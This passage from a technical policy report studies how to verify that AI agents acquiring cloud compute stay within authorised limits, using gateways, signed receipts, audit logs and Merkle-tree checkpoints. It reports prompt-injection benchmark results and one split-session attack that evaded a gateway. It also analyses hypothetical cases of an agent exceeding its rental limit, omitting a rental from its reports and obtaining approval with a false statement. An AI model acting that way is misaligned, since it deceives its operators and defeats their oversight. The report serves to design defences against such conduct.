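| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

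The result on data theft depends on someone having listed every dangerous combination. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Speed was not a problem, since nearly all checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond.

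Most of the direct-harm attacks that got through were single actions within the agent's scope. The gateway also does not check whether an action's details, such as the number of accelerators in a rental, are harmful. Its budget caps computing costs, and that cap could be set to the $36,000 limit, but it does not cap the number of machines an agent holds at once.

It also loses its record of the agent's actions when a session ends. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants against the system, and the only one that succeeded split the forbidden steps between two sessions. An agent that rents computers throughout March would probably run many sessions, so the total of 200 would have to carry over from one session to the next.

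These results come from synthetic benchmarks and from attacks that Muruaga designed. They suggest that a developer who wants to restrain an agent can do it much better with a gateway than with instructions alone. They provide little evidence about whether a foreign government can believe the developer, because the tests assume that nobody has tampered with the gateway, the policy or the evidence store, and a frontier AI developer would run all three itself.

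### Committing to the agent's instructions

A signed limit on resources does not record what the operator told the agent to do. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF in May, Nelson (2026) proposes a way to record both. The operator shows the user the instructions it intends to give the agent, along with the proposed permissions and dates. The user signs a receipt containing the permissions and a hash of the instructions, and sends it to an append-only log. The agent must wait for the log to confirm the entry before starting, so investigators later have evidence that the user granted permission before the agent acted.

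Suppose the instructions at signing were to rent up to 200 accelerators at a time, and the operator later changed them to "rent whatever is available". Anyone who obtained the new text could show from its hash that the user had not approved it. But they would need to see the instructions the agent actually received, which the operator holds.

Nelson designed the receipt to protect users from operators, but in the rental example the developer is both, so it could sign a receipt for any instructions. The hash would still be useful in a halt dispute, because it would help distinguish an agent that disobeyed from one that followed orders. If the developer had committed to instructions telling the agent to rent 260 accelerators, it could hardly claim that the agent had acted on its own. The agreement would then need a rule for whether such an instruction counts as a grant when the signed limit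 is 200.

Receipts can also authorize sub-agents. A sub-receipt contains its parent receipt's identifier and the delegating agent's signature. The checking software rejects a sub-receipt if its scope goes beyond the parent's. If the original receipt does not cover an action, the user can sign a *micro-receipt* for that action alone.

The format fits the rental poorly because its required fields describe each permitted action by an operation and a resource, with no separate field for a quantity. The developer could put the 200-accelerator limit in an optional metadata field, but checking software that follows the draft will ignore any metadata it does not recognise. The draft also specifies only two signature schemes, neither post-quantum. Nelson's company, Authproof, runs a hosted service based on the protocol. The May version expired on 22 November 2026, as IETF drafts do after six months.

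### Taking authority back

A developer that loses confidence in its agent on 10 March needs to cancel a grant that runs until the 31st. It can revoke the grant, which works if the provider checks for revocation before each order, or it can stop renewing the agent's identity credential. If that credential lasts an hour, the agent can place orders for at most another hour, even if the provider never learns of the cancellation. A provider that cannot check for revocation has to either refuse the order and risk turning away a legitimate customer, or accept it and risk filling an order under a cancelled grant. Muruaga's system refuses whenever it cannot verify authority, which seems the right default for large amounts of computing.

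Revocation stops new orders but does not end rentals that have already begun. If the agent holds 200 accelerators when the developer cancels the grant, they keep running at $500 an hour until someone shuts them down. The developer should state in the grant whether the provider must shut them down. The grant should also cover sub-agents, whose credentials may still look valid after the parent agent loses its authority.

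The agreement would need a rule for when a revocation takes effect. Suppose the developer cancels the grant at noon, the agent rents 50 accelerators at 12:05, and the provider receives the notice at 12:10. The rental would be unauthorized according to the developer's records but authorized according to the provider's. If the revocation takes effect at noon, a developer that acts quickly to restrain its agent could trigger a halt against itself. If it takes effect when the provider acknowledges the notice, the developer avoids that penalty and has a reason to make sure the notice arrives.

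### Ordinary language and shared accounts

An employee is more likely to write "you can use up to 200 accelerators this month" than to fill in the fields of a credential. That sentence could limit the agent to 200 at a time, 200 per order, or 200 in total for the month. The March rentals reached 260 accelerators both at one time and in total, which exceeds the limit on those two readings, but no single order exceeded 200.

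South and colleagues conclude that instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise to serve as limits by themselves. They suggest having a language model translate the employee's sentence into a structured rule for the employee to correct and approve. This helps only if the employee catches mistakes, such as "per order" where the rule should say "at any moment". NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, which is another reason to prefer one careful review of a monthly grant.

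They also distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about which provider an agent may use or how much it may spend. A task limit such as "Rent computers only for safety testing" is much harder to enforce, because a provider would have to know what the machines are running. A trigger based on acquisitions mostly needs resource limits, so it is easier to write than a rule about what agents may work on.

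Nelson suggests working out the permissions from a trial run. The agent attempts the task in a sandbox without access to real resources, while the software records everything the agent tries to use. The user then approves a list based on that record. The list is likely to be more realistic than a guess, but it may include more than the task requires, since the agent may try to use things it doesn't need. The agent could also behave differently with real resources.

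A precise grant achieves little if the agent can act through someone else's account. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and company credentials, and that many developers run agents on their own machines with all their own access rights. If the purchasing agent uses an engineer's login, the March credential is never used. Giving the agent its own account isn't enough, because NIST also warns that agents can find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The developer also has to block access through other credentials, for example by having the provider reject any order from the company's accounts that has neither a grant nor proof that a person placed it.

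### Stolen signing keys

An attacker who steals a signing key can do serious damage with signatures that all verify. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to create their own login tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* found that they had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They had access to some accounts for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

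Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. A separate flaw led its business email service to accept tokens signed with the consumer key. The State Department discovered the intrusion through unusual entries in its own mail-access logs. When the Board published its review, Microsoft had still not established how the hackers got the key.

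The case is a reason to replace the keys that sign a developer's grants on a fixed schedule, and for providers to reject a key used outside its purpose. A key meant for test systems, for example, should not be able to authorize a rental of 200 accelerators. Keeping the signing key in hardware that never releases it would make the key much harder to copy, though an intruder who controls the connected computer might still get the hardware to sign. The State Department's experience also suggests that someone other than the key's owner should watch how services use the key.

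The suspected thief in the Microsoft case was working for a foreign state, and a halt agreement would give states more reasons to steal keys. Besides forging grants with the employee's key, a thief could use the agent's key to place orders in the agent's name and fake a breach of the agreement. That could suit a government that wanted its rival's training to stop.

A developer that had broken the agreement could claim that someone had stolen its key, and a verifying state would find that hard to disprove. If a grant counts only when its hash reached the verifying state beforehand, a forged grant will usually be missing from that state's list. Forged orders need a different rule, such as holding the developer responsible for everything its keys sign until it reports a theft. That would be harsh if a foreign government really had stolen the key, so the agreement might let the developer present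 evidence of the theft before a halt begins.

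## Recording what the agent did and what the operator was told

A credential shows what the developer allowed its agent to acquire. An investigator also needs to know what the agent did with that permission, and what the developer was told about it and when. Most companies keep logs, but these usually record separate events in separate systems. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel. The traveller's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Without records that link the request to the purchase, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

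### Four kinds of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and any outside service each record their own part in a transaction. They define four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | Example from the March rental |
|---|---|---|
| **Interaction** | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The agent reports a rental to an employee |
| **Action** | A call to a tool or an outside service | The agent orders 60 accelerators |
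| **Delegation** | One party passing authority to another, with its limits | The purchasing agent lets a sub-agent place orders |
| **Authorization transition** | A change in what the agent may do | The limit goes from zero to 200 accelerators on 1 March |

Two identifiers link the records. All records that result from one request share a trace identifier, and each record also includes the identifier of the event that led to it. The agent sends both with its order, for example in an HTTP header, and the provider copies them into its own record. An investigator can then trace an order for 60 accelerators back to the instruction behind it. If the agent omits the identifiers, the investigator has to match the records by account, time and order size.

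The draft is unclear about who writes the action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, while another places them "at the boundary where the action took effect", which for a rental would be the provider's system. This matters because the third rental is missing from the agent's log but appears on the provider's bill. An agreement should therefore require the provider to write action records.

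The sample action record also names the agent, the service and the operation, but has no field for details such as the number of accelerators. Zhao found the same gap in another draft standard. The field names are only placeholders, so the drafters could still add a field for such details.

The architecture requires a separate auditing service because an agent's own record of its actions cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. The service must be separate in function, but one company may run both it and the agent. A developer with its own data centre could fill every role, and the draft does not solve the case in which the parties in all the roles collude.

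The proposal has no formal standing yet. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda included half an hour on the group's scope and charter, and listed companies' provisioning of cloud computing among the use cases. The current draft expires on 11 March 2027.

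### Finding the authority in force at a given minute

An agent's authority can change while it works, as people approve more, cut limits or let a grant expire. Each authorization transition record gives the old state, the new state, the time, the cause and the person or system responsible. To find the authority in force at a particular minute, an auditor puts the records in order and takes the new state from the latest one up to that minute. If the limit changes to *L*₁, *L*₂, … at times *t*₁ < *t*₂ < …, then the limit at time *t* is

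*L*(*t*) = *L*ₖ, where *k* is the largest *i* with *tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

Suppose the three rentals begin at the times below and that, for this calculation only, an employee raises the limit to 260 on the afternoon of 5 March.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Limit in force | Accelerators held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 00:00 | The grant takes effect | 200 | 0 |
| 4 March, 09:00 | First rental begins | 200 | 120 |
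| 4 March, 12:00 | Second rental begins | 200 | 200 |
| 5 March, 10:00 | Third rental begins | 200 | **260** |
| 5 March, 14:00 | An employee raises the limit | 260 | 260 |
| 6 March, 01:00 | First rental ends | 260 | 140 |

At 10:00 on 5 March, the latest transition is the original grant, so the limit is 200 and the agent exceeds it by 60. The increase ends the breach after four hours but does not retroactively authorize the earlier order. Without the increase, the breach would have lasted 15 hours, until the first rental ended.

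The old state in each record can reveal missing transitions. The record from 14:00 should give the old limit as 200. If it gives 230, at least one earlier transition is missing. This check would not detect two missing transitions that cancelled out, such as a rise to 260 and a return to 200.

Replaying the records works only if their timestamps are correct. A developer that could backdate the increase to 09:00 could hide the entire breach. An increase, like the original grant, should therefore count only from the moment its hash reaches the verifying state.

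The draft's samples show why an auditor should replay the transitions even when an action record includes a copy of the agent's permissions. In one sample, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the record lists permission to write to the calendar. In another sample with the same trace identifier, a user's approval at 10:02 extends the permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing. If the samples are read as one history, the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably wrote the samples separately to illustrate the format, but an auditor who looked only at the action record would have missed the problem. The transition sample also names the user who approved the change but not the agent whose permission changed, which would be a problem when several sub-agents share a trace.

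### The agent's transcript

The draft has samples of three record types but none of an interaction record, which would hold a notice to the operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz's main candidate for conversations is the format that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. Each record is a transcript of one session, containing messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. An identifier can link a tool call to its result, so an auditor can see the agent's order for 120 accelerators and the provider's reply. Another field can name the software that made the recording.

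Many of the format's useful fields are optional. In the February 2026 version, an entry does not need a time, a tool call does not need the identifier that links it to a result, and a transcript with no entries is valid. A developer could follow the format and still produce a signed record that does not show whether two rentals overlapped. An agreement that used the format would have to make these fields compulsory for acquisitions.

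The signature protects a transcript only once it is signed. Birkholz and colleagues require software that builds a record during a session to sign it at the end or at set intervals. If the purchasing agent's session lasts two days and the harness signs only at the end, someone has up to two days to delete the third rental from the transcript without leaving a trace. Signing every hour would leave less time for tampering, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

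Logging the agent's reasoning could help an auditor distinguish a crash from concealment, because the reasoning might include a plan to hide the order. But some agents do not expose their reasoning, and some model providers encrypt it, so the auditor needs the provider's cooperation to read it. A frontier developer running its own model would control this evidence about its own agent.

### Five facts behind "the operator knew"

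Disclosure is harder to prove than a grant. A grant exists once the operator issues it, but the operator learns of a rental only if the news reaches a person who understands it. The statement "the operator knew" combines five facts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Fact | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone sent a notice** | The notice's hash, which reached the verifying state at a known time | Whether the notice also went to the employee |
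| **It arrived** | The mail server's delivery record | Whether anyone looked at it |
| **The employee opened it** | An acknowledgement signed with the employee's key | Whether the employee read it, or software signed automatically |
| **The employee understood it** | A fitting response, such as cancelling the excess rental | What the employee understood if there was no response |
| **It was accurate** | The provider's bill | Whether the agent also rented from someone else |

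An agreement can reasonably require the first three and the fifth. A rule that depended on what the employee understood would lead to disputes that are hard to settle. The drafters could instead require an action, such as shutting down any rental above the limit within a few hours of the notice.

Accuracy does not follow from the other four, because an employee can receive, read and fully understand a notice that is false. Testing the agent's own reports requires separately measuring the share of its statements that are true and the share of real acquisitions that it reports.

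If the agent reports only the first two of the three March rentals and describes both correctly, all its statements are true, but it has left out 3,000 of the 11,000 accelerator-hours. It would still get a perfect score on an evaluation that counted only false statements. A developer could measure how much of its renting the agent reports by comparing its notices with providers' bills over many purchases. Tests with a simulated provider would be cheaper, though the agent might report differently when it spends real money.

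The developer can also rely less on the agent's honesty. The harness could copy the number of accelerators, price and start time directly from the provider's confirmation. Better still, the provider could message a named employee directly whenever someone places an order from the agent's account. A crash in the harness would not stop that message, and the agent could not leave anything out of it.

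### Receipts and the need for a third party

People usually rely on signed receipts because recipients may want to deny that a message arrived. Under the halt trigger, however, the developer wants to show that it knew about the rental, and its employee can sign a receipt at any time, even for a notice that the agent never sent. The receipt is therefore useful only if its hash reached the verifying state before the deadline. If the agreement also punished operators that knew of a breach and did nothing, some developers would have a reason to deny receiving a notice.

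The developer and the verifying state face the usual problem that neither can safely go first. The developer needs a signed receipt for the hash of each notice, but a hostile state could keep the hash and send no receipt. If the developer demanded the receipt first, the state would be signing for a hash it did not have.

This is a *fair exchange* problem, in which either both sides should get what they want or neither should. The cryptography paper *A fair protocol for signing contracts* states that contract signing cannot be fair unless the parties rely on a trusted third party. For an exchange with a fixed number of messages, an informal argument shows why. The side that sends the last message either side needs will receive nothing useful afterwards, so it must already have what it wants and can stop without sending that message. Adding another round only changes which message is last.

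A third party can solve this by collecting both items before passing either on, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe for two strangers exchanging identity cards. But both sides have to trust the third party, and every notice has to pass through it. The contract-signing paper proposes a lighter arrangement that is probabilistically fair. If one side has obtained the other's signature, the probability that the other side can do the same is close to one. A judge steps in only if someone is dishonest. It rules from a simple computation without consulting earlier verdicts, so it doesn't need to keep records on either side, which might appeal to two rival governments.

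Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's protocol also uses the third party only when one side cheats or crashes. It lets either side force a timely and fair end to the exchange without the other's cooperation. For example, if the verifying state had not sent a receipt within an hour, the developer could turn to the third party instead of waiting for the state to reply.

Someone still has to choose the third party. It could be an international body, or a group of countries could share the job so that no single country could withhold a receipt. The third party would only need to confirm that a hash arrived, so it would not have to read any notices.

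### When the notice should come

A notice before an acquisition gives the operator a chance to prevent it. Just before 10:00 on 5 March, the agent could have written that it held 200 accelerators and wanted 60 more. If it had to wait for a reply, the notice would be a request for a new grant. If it could go ahead after ten minutes of silence, the agreement would need to specify whether silence counts as permission. An advance notice also describes only a plan, and the provider may supply fewer machines or charge a different price.

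A notice sent afterwards can include what the provider supplied, but by then the operator can only limit the damage. The extra 60 accelerators cost $150 an hour, so under the 24-hour notice rule the agent could spend $3,600 on the third rental before the employee had to be notified.

Periodic summaries create less work but arrive later. The third rental ends at noon on 7 March, so a weekly summary on 8 March would come too late to stop any of it. But a summary can report how many accelerators the agent holds in total. A busy employee who received three correct notices, for 120, 80 and 60 accelerators, would not realize that the agent held 260 at once without working out which rentals were still running.

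A sensible rule would require approval before large acquisitions and a notice after each one that includes everything the agent holds. Summaries would be enough for small purchases. The rule would also need to count small purchases together, or an agent could divide one large acquisition into many small ones. The developer would need separate software to block orders awaiting approval, since Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their records for investigations after the fact.

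### Permission obtained with a false statement

An agent can also get permission by misleading the person who grants it. Suppose that at 09:50 on 5 March, the agent asks an employee to raise its limit to 260 accelerators. It says that the first rental will end at noon, so the agent will exceed the usual limit for only two hours. The employee agrees, but the first rental runs until 01:00 the next morning, and the agent holds 260 accelerators for 15 hours.

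Every record of the approval would pass inspection. The transition from 200 to 260 comes before the order, the right person signed it, and its hash reached the verifying state on time. The halt trigger, read literally, does not apply because the operator granted the acquisition. The records show that the employee consented, but not that the consent was based on a false end time.

Zhao's method of tying each approval to the details of an action does not help here, because the agent rented the 260 accelerators the employee had approved, and only the reason given for renting them was false.

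One remedy is to store the agent's request with the grant, so that an auditor can compare the request's factual statements with the provider's records. Another is to have the approval screen take the rental's end time from the provider's system rather than the agent. The simplest is to write the reason into the permission as a limit, allowing 260 accelerators until noon on 5 March and 200 after that. The agent would then exceed its grant at noon, and the auditor would not have to decide whether anyone had lied.

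Some reasons are harder to turn into limits. If the agent said it needed the accelerators for safety tests but used them for something else, the provider's bill would not show this. The agreement would need a rule for when a false statement cancels a grant. If any error were enough, a hostile government could use a mistyped time to cancel a grant, so the rule should probably cover only statements that affected the decision. A wrong end time could matter even if it was an honest mistake, because the employee consented to a two-hour overlap. The agent's intentions would matter more for deciding how dangerous it is.

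### The notices for the three rentals

In the original example, nobody raised the limit and the agent made no false request. The disclosure claim remained undecided on the worksheet because nobody had produced the notices. Suppose the developer now produces them, and the verifying state compares them with its list of hashes.

| | 120 accelerators | 80 accelerators | 60 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
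| **Rental began** | 4 March, 09:00 | 4 March, 12:00 | 5 March, 10:00 |
| **Notice due by** | 5 March, 09:00 | 5 March, 12:00 | 6 March, 10:00 |
| **Hash reached the verifying state** | 4 March, 09:04 | 4 March, 12:05 | Never |
| **Notice reached the employee** | 4 March, 09:04 | 4 March, 12:05 | Never |
| **Employee opened it** | 4 March, 09:31 | 6 March, 08:15 | No notice |
| **Notice matches the bill** | Yes | Yes | No notice |
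| **Result under the notice rule** | Met | Met | Contradicted |

The second notice meets the rule because the rule only requires the employee to receive it. The employee did not open it for almost two days, and by then the second rental had ended. If the drafters want the operator to know what its agent is doing while it is doing it, the rule should also set a deadline for opening notices.

No notice of the third rental exists. The harness both writes the agent's log and sends the notices, so a single crash could explain the gap in the log and the missing notice. The missing notice therefore adds little to the evidence that the agent hid the rental. If the verifying state's list of hashes is complete, though, it does show that the developer broke its notice rule, whatever the cause. The developer could challenge the list by producing a receipt for a hash missing from it.

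If the provider's invoice reaches the developer's accounts department on 9 March, the developer has the information on file, but it arrived three days late and went to the wrong office. An agreement could accept invoices as notice if they went to the named employee and arrived on time.

### What the records reveal

Records detailed enough to settle these disputes could also expose a lot about the developer. Prompts and tool calls may contain personal data, trade secrets and passwords. Birkholz and colleagues add that software versions can help attackers find known weaknesses, and that folder names reveal how a company organises its files. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that, even without the contents, the linked identifiers show a project's size and structure and who took part in it.

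Flanagan notes that an agent's instructions can reveal what a person wanted to achieve and under what constraints, whereas a list of visited websites reveals much less. Similarly, in AI research, a reader could learn little about an experiment from an order for 60 accelerators, but the instruction that led to the order might describe the experiment in full.

Both drafts allow the developer to register a hash and keep the contents to itself. Even if an added random number keeps the verifying state from guessing the contents, the state still learns when the developer registered each record, and a sudden run of hashes could indicate the start of a large project. The developer could hide this by sending one hash every hour to cover that hour's notices, even if there were none. The state would then know when each notice was made to within an hour, which is precise enough for a 24-hour deadline.

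If the developer deletes a notice, the remaining hash shows that the developer registered something on 4 March, but not what the notice said. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping transcripts for at least 12 months, and note that long retention can conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data. A dispute between governments could easily arise after 12 months, so the agreement could require the developer to keep a short list of facts about each acquisition for many years and allow it to delete most prompts sooner. The text of any request for more authority should stay with the grant, because without it nobody could discover that the agent had misled the employee.

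Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each outside service a different identifier for the same chain of work, so that services cannot combine what they know. But two cloud providers that see different identifiers cannot tell that their rentals belong to the same agent, so nobody can check its total against the limit of 200. They also suggest encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. That auditor could add up the rentals from both providers without either provider learning about the other's.

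## Making later changes to the records visible

Under the notice rule, the verifying state stores a separate hash for every notice. That works for three rentals, but an agent may take thousands of actions a day, and nobody knows in advance which ones will be disputed. The developer can instead build its log so that one short hash covers every entry, and send only that hash abroad.

### Chaining the entries

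Suppose the agent's log for March has eight entries. The third rental is missing, as before.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, 00:00 | The grant takes effect |
| 2 | 4 March, 09:00 | The agent rents 120 accelerators |
| 3 | 4 March, 09:04 | Notice of the first rental |
| 4 | 4 March, 12:00 | The agent rents 80 accelerators |
| 5 | 4 March, 12:05 | Notice of the second rental |
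| 6 | 6 March, 01:00 | The first rental ends |
| 7 | 6 March, 04:00 | The second rental ends |
| 8 | 1 April, 00:00 | The grant expires |

In a *hash chain*, every entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an engineer later changes 120 to 60 in entry 2, so that all three rentals seem to fit within the limit of 200. The hash of entry 2 then no longer matches the copy in entry 3. The engineer can replace that copy, but doing so changes the hash of entry 3, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Continuing these repairs through entry 8 makes the whole chain consistent again, and a computer could repair a million entries this way in seconds.

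A chain alone can therefore reveal careless tampering, or tampering by an intruder who can reach only part of the log, but not tampering by the log's keeper. To detect that, an outsider needs a *checkpoint*, a signed summary of the log at one moment. For a chain, the hash of the last entry is enough of a summary. If the verifying state received the hash of entry 8 on 1 April, the engineer's rewritten chain will end in a different hash, and the state will know that something changed.

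Chains are also slow to check. To show that entry 2 belongs to the log the checkpoint covers, the developer has to supply every link from entry 2 to the end.

### From a chain to a tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presented a faster design for tamper-evident logs. Many earlier designs assumed that the log's keeper was honest until an attacker broke in. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the keeper could never be trusted, which fits a developer that keeps its own log. Their prototype proved one event's place in a log of 80 million events with 3 kilobytes of data, while they estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes.

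The design uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. The developer hashes each of the eight entries to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and does the same for the other pairs. Two further rounds produce a single hash, called the *root*, which depends on every entry:

*h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), *h*₅₋₈ = H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈), root = H(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈)

Suppose the verifying state holds the root and wants proof that the log contains entry 4, the rental of 80 accelerators. The developer sends the entry and the hashes *h*₃, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The state uses them to recompute the root and checks that the result matches the root it holds.

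| Step | The state hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 4 | *h*₄ |
| 2 | *h*₃ and *h*₄ | *h*₃₄ |
| 3 | *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ | *h*₁₋₄ |
| 4 | *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈ | The root |

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 4 was in the log when the developer made the checkpoint. Changing 80 to 60 would change *h*₄ and every hash computed from it, and finding other hashes that produce the old root is infeasible.

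Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. At 32 bytes per hash, the sizes are:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |

The proof also reveals only hashes of the other entries. A developer can therefore show a foreign government one rental without showing what its agent did the rest of the month, as long as the developer adds a random number to each short entry before hashing it.

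A government will more often want to see every rental than one particular entry. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree to support such searches by adding a summary to each branch, for example whether the entries below it include a rental. The hashes also cover these summaries. The keeper can leave a branch out of its answer only by showing that the branch's summary lists no rentals. If it mislabelled a rental, anyone who later opened that entry would see the false label. The same method lets a keeper delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help a developer that has to erase personal data from prompts but keep its acquisition records.

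### Proving that the log only grew

The state also needs to know that April's log still contains everything in March's. Suppose it received a checkpoint at 02:00 on 6 March, when the log had six entries, and another on 1 April, when it had eight. The root for six entries is H(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆). The developer sends the hashes *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The state combines *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₆ and compares the result with the earlier checkpoint. It then computes *h*₅₋₈ from *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, combines that with *h*₁₋₄, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs.

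This check would expose a developer that discovered the third rental late and tried to hide the delay. If the developer inserted a notice backdated to 10:04 on 5 March between entries 5 and 6, the first six entries would include that notice, and no proof could connect them to the checkpoint from 6 March. The developer could still add the notice at the end of the log, where its position would show that it arrived late.

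### Two versions of the same log

A keeper can pass all these checks by maintaining two logs, one for the host state's inspectors that records the third rental and one for the verifying state that omits it. Both logs are append-only, and every proof verifies against the checkpoint its reader holds. This is called a *fork* or split view.

The two governments can detect the conflicting histories by comparing checkpoints. If they hold different roots for a log of the same length, both signed with the developer's key, they can prove to anyone that the developer kept two histories, unless someone stole the key. If the checkpoints cover different lengths, the governments can ask the developer to prove that one log extends the other, which it cannot do.

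In Crosby and Wallach's design, tamper evidence depends on whoever adds an entry immediately passing the resulting checkpoint to auditors, at least one auditor being incorruptible, and some auditor examining every checkpoint. A log keeper that knows nobody will check a particular entry can change it without being detected. The design also assumes that the party submitting an entry behaves correctly while doing so. A developer's harness submits the entries and the developer keeps the log, so the scheme can protect an entry only after its checkpoint has left the company.

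### How browsers watch certificate authorities

The web has used this kind of log for more than a decade. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. The owners of the affected sites had no public record to check for certificates in their names.

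Google engineers responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Google launched the first log in 2013. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, noted that the system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach had described them.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, currently at most 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari require promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. Some watchers check that each log only adds entries. Others search the logs for particular names, and a site's owner can get an email whenever an authority issues a certificate for the site's domain.

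In 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then a major authority, had issued it. Investigations found 187 certificates that Symantec had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. From June 2016, Chrome required Symantec to log all its new certificates, and it extended the rule to every authority in 2018. The logs gave Google the evidence to act, although they hadn't prevented Symantec from issuing the certificates.

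Part of this success would carry over to a halt agreement. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, and developers would have the same incentive to register grants if unregistered ones didn't count. But they would have no such incentive to log an unauthorized rental unless providers refused orders without proof of logging.

Google also knew which certificates it had requested, so it could recognise a false one. A foreign government reading an agent's log doesn't know which entries should be there. The cloud provider knows which rentals it supplied and could check that the log contains them all, but it would need access to those entries, whereas anyone can read the certificate logs.

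### Proving that the grant came first

Suppose the developer learns from an invoice about the third rental on 9 March. An employee then writes a second version of the grant with a limit of 260 accelerators, backdates it to 09:00 on 5 March, and signs it with the genuine key. If the verifying state accepts that date, it will treat the unauthorized rental as authorized, and no halt will be due.

The employee can't add the new grant to a checkpoint that the state already holds. A checkpoint taken between 09:00 and 10:00 on 5 March would show whether the grant is genuine, because a genuine grant would be in it. But if the developer sends checkpoints only at midnight, it has 14 hours from the start of the third rental to insert a grant into the log ahead of the order, and with weekly checkpoints it could have days.

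The rule that a grant counts only once an outside party receives its hash closes this gap. A checkpoint covering the grant would work equally well, but with hourly checkpoints an agent might have to wait up to an hour before using a new permission. A service that issues a signed receipt for each grant as it arrives would remove most of that delay.

Even then, the sequence of events can depend on two clocks. If the receipt is stamped 09:59:58 and the provider recorded the order at 10:00:01, a small error in either clock could mean that the order actually came first. The agent can avoid relying on the clocks by sending the receipt with its order and having the provider store a copy. The order must then have come after the outside party received the grant, because the receipt didn't exist before that.

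A developer could register several grants and later reveal only the one it needs. To prevent this, the agreement could require each grant to contain the hash of the one it replaces, and require the developer to open every registered grant when a dispute begins. Any hash the developer couldn't or wouldn't open would count against it.

The receipt rule would sometimes penalize honest developers. For example, an employee might approve an urgent rental at 09:50 and lose the network connection before the hash is sent. The agreement could forbid large acquisitions during an outage, which is safer than accepting explanations afterwards.

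### Who should hold the checkpoints

The simplest arrangement is to send checkpoints directly to the verifying state, which can then check the log itself. This is less useful for convincing anyone else, because a hostile state could deny having received a checkpoint. Several kinds of outside party could hold the checkpoints instead.

| Holder | What both states must trust | Main difficulty between rivals |
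|---|---|---|
| **Timestamping authority**, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority's honesty and clock | It operates under some government's law |
| **Transparency service**, which keeps a public log like those for certificates | That it shows everyone the same log | Someone must compare its checkpoints |
| **Group of witnesses**, which sign each checkpoint | That most of them are honest | Choosing them, and coping with refusals |
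| **Public blockchain**, a shared record kept by many computers | That the network keeps running and nobody can rewrite it | Political acceptance, and interruptions to the service |

A group of witnesses can make forks very difficult. Each witness signs a checkpoint only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. Suppose the agreement requires at least *k* of *n* named witnesses to sign each checkpoint. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, a developer would need two groups of *k* signers. Any two such groups share at least 2*k* − *n* members, who would have to cheat by signing both checkpoints.

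| Witnesses (*n*) | Signatures needed (*k*) | Witnesses that can refuse without blocking a checkpoint | Witnesses that must cheat for a fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If each state supplies one witness and a third is neutral, the host state's witness could enable a fork by itself. Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses would be more robust, and a single hostile government could not stop the developer from registering its records.

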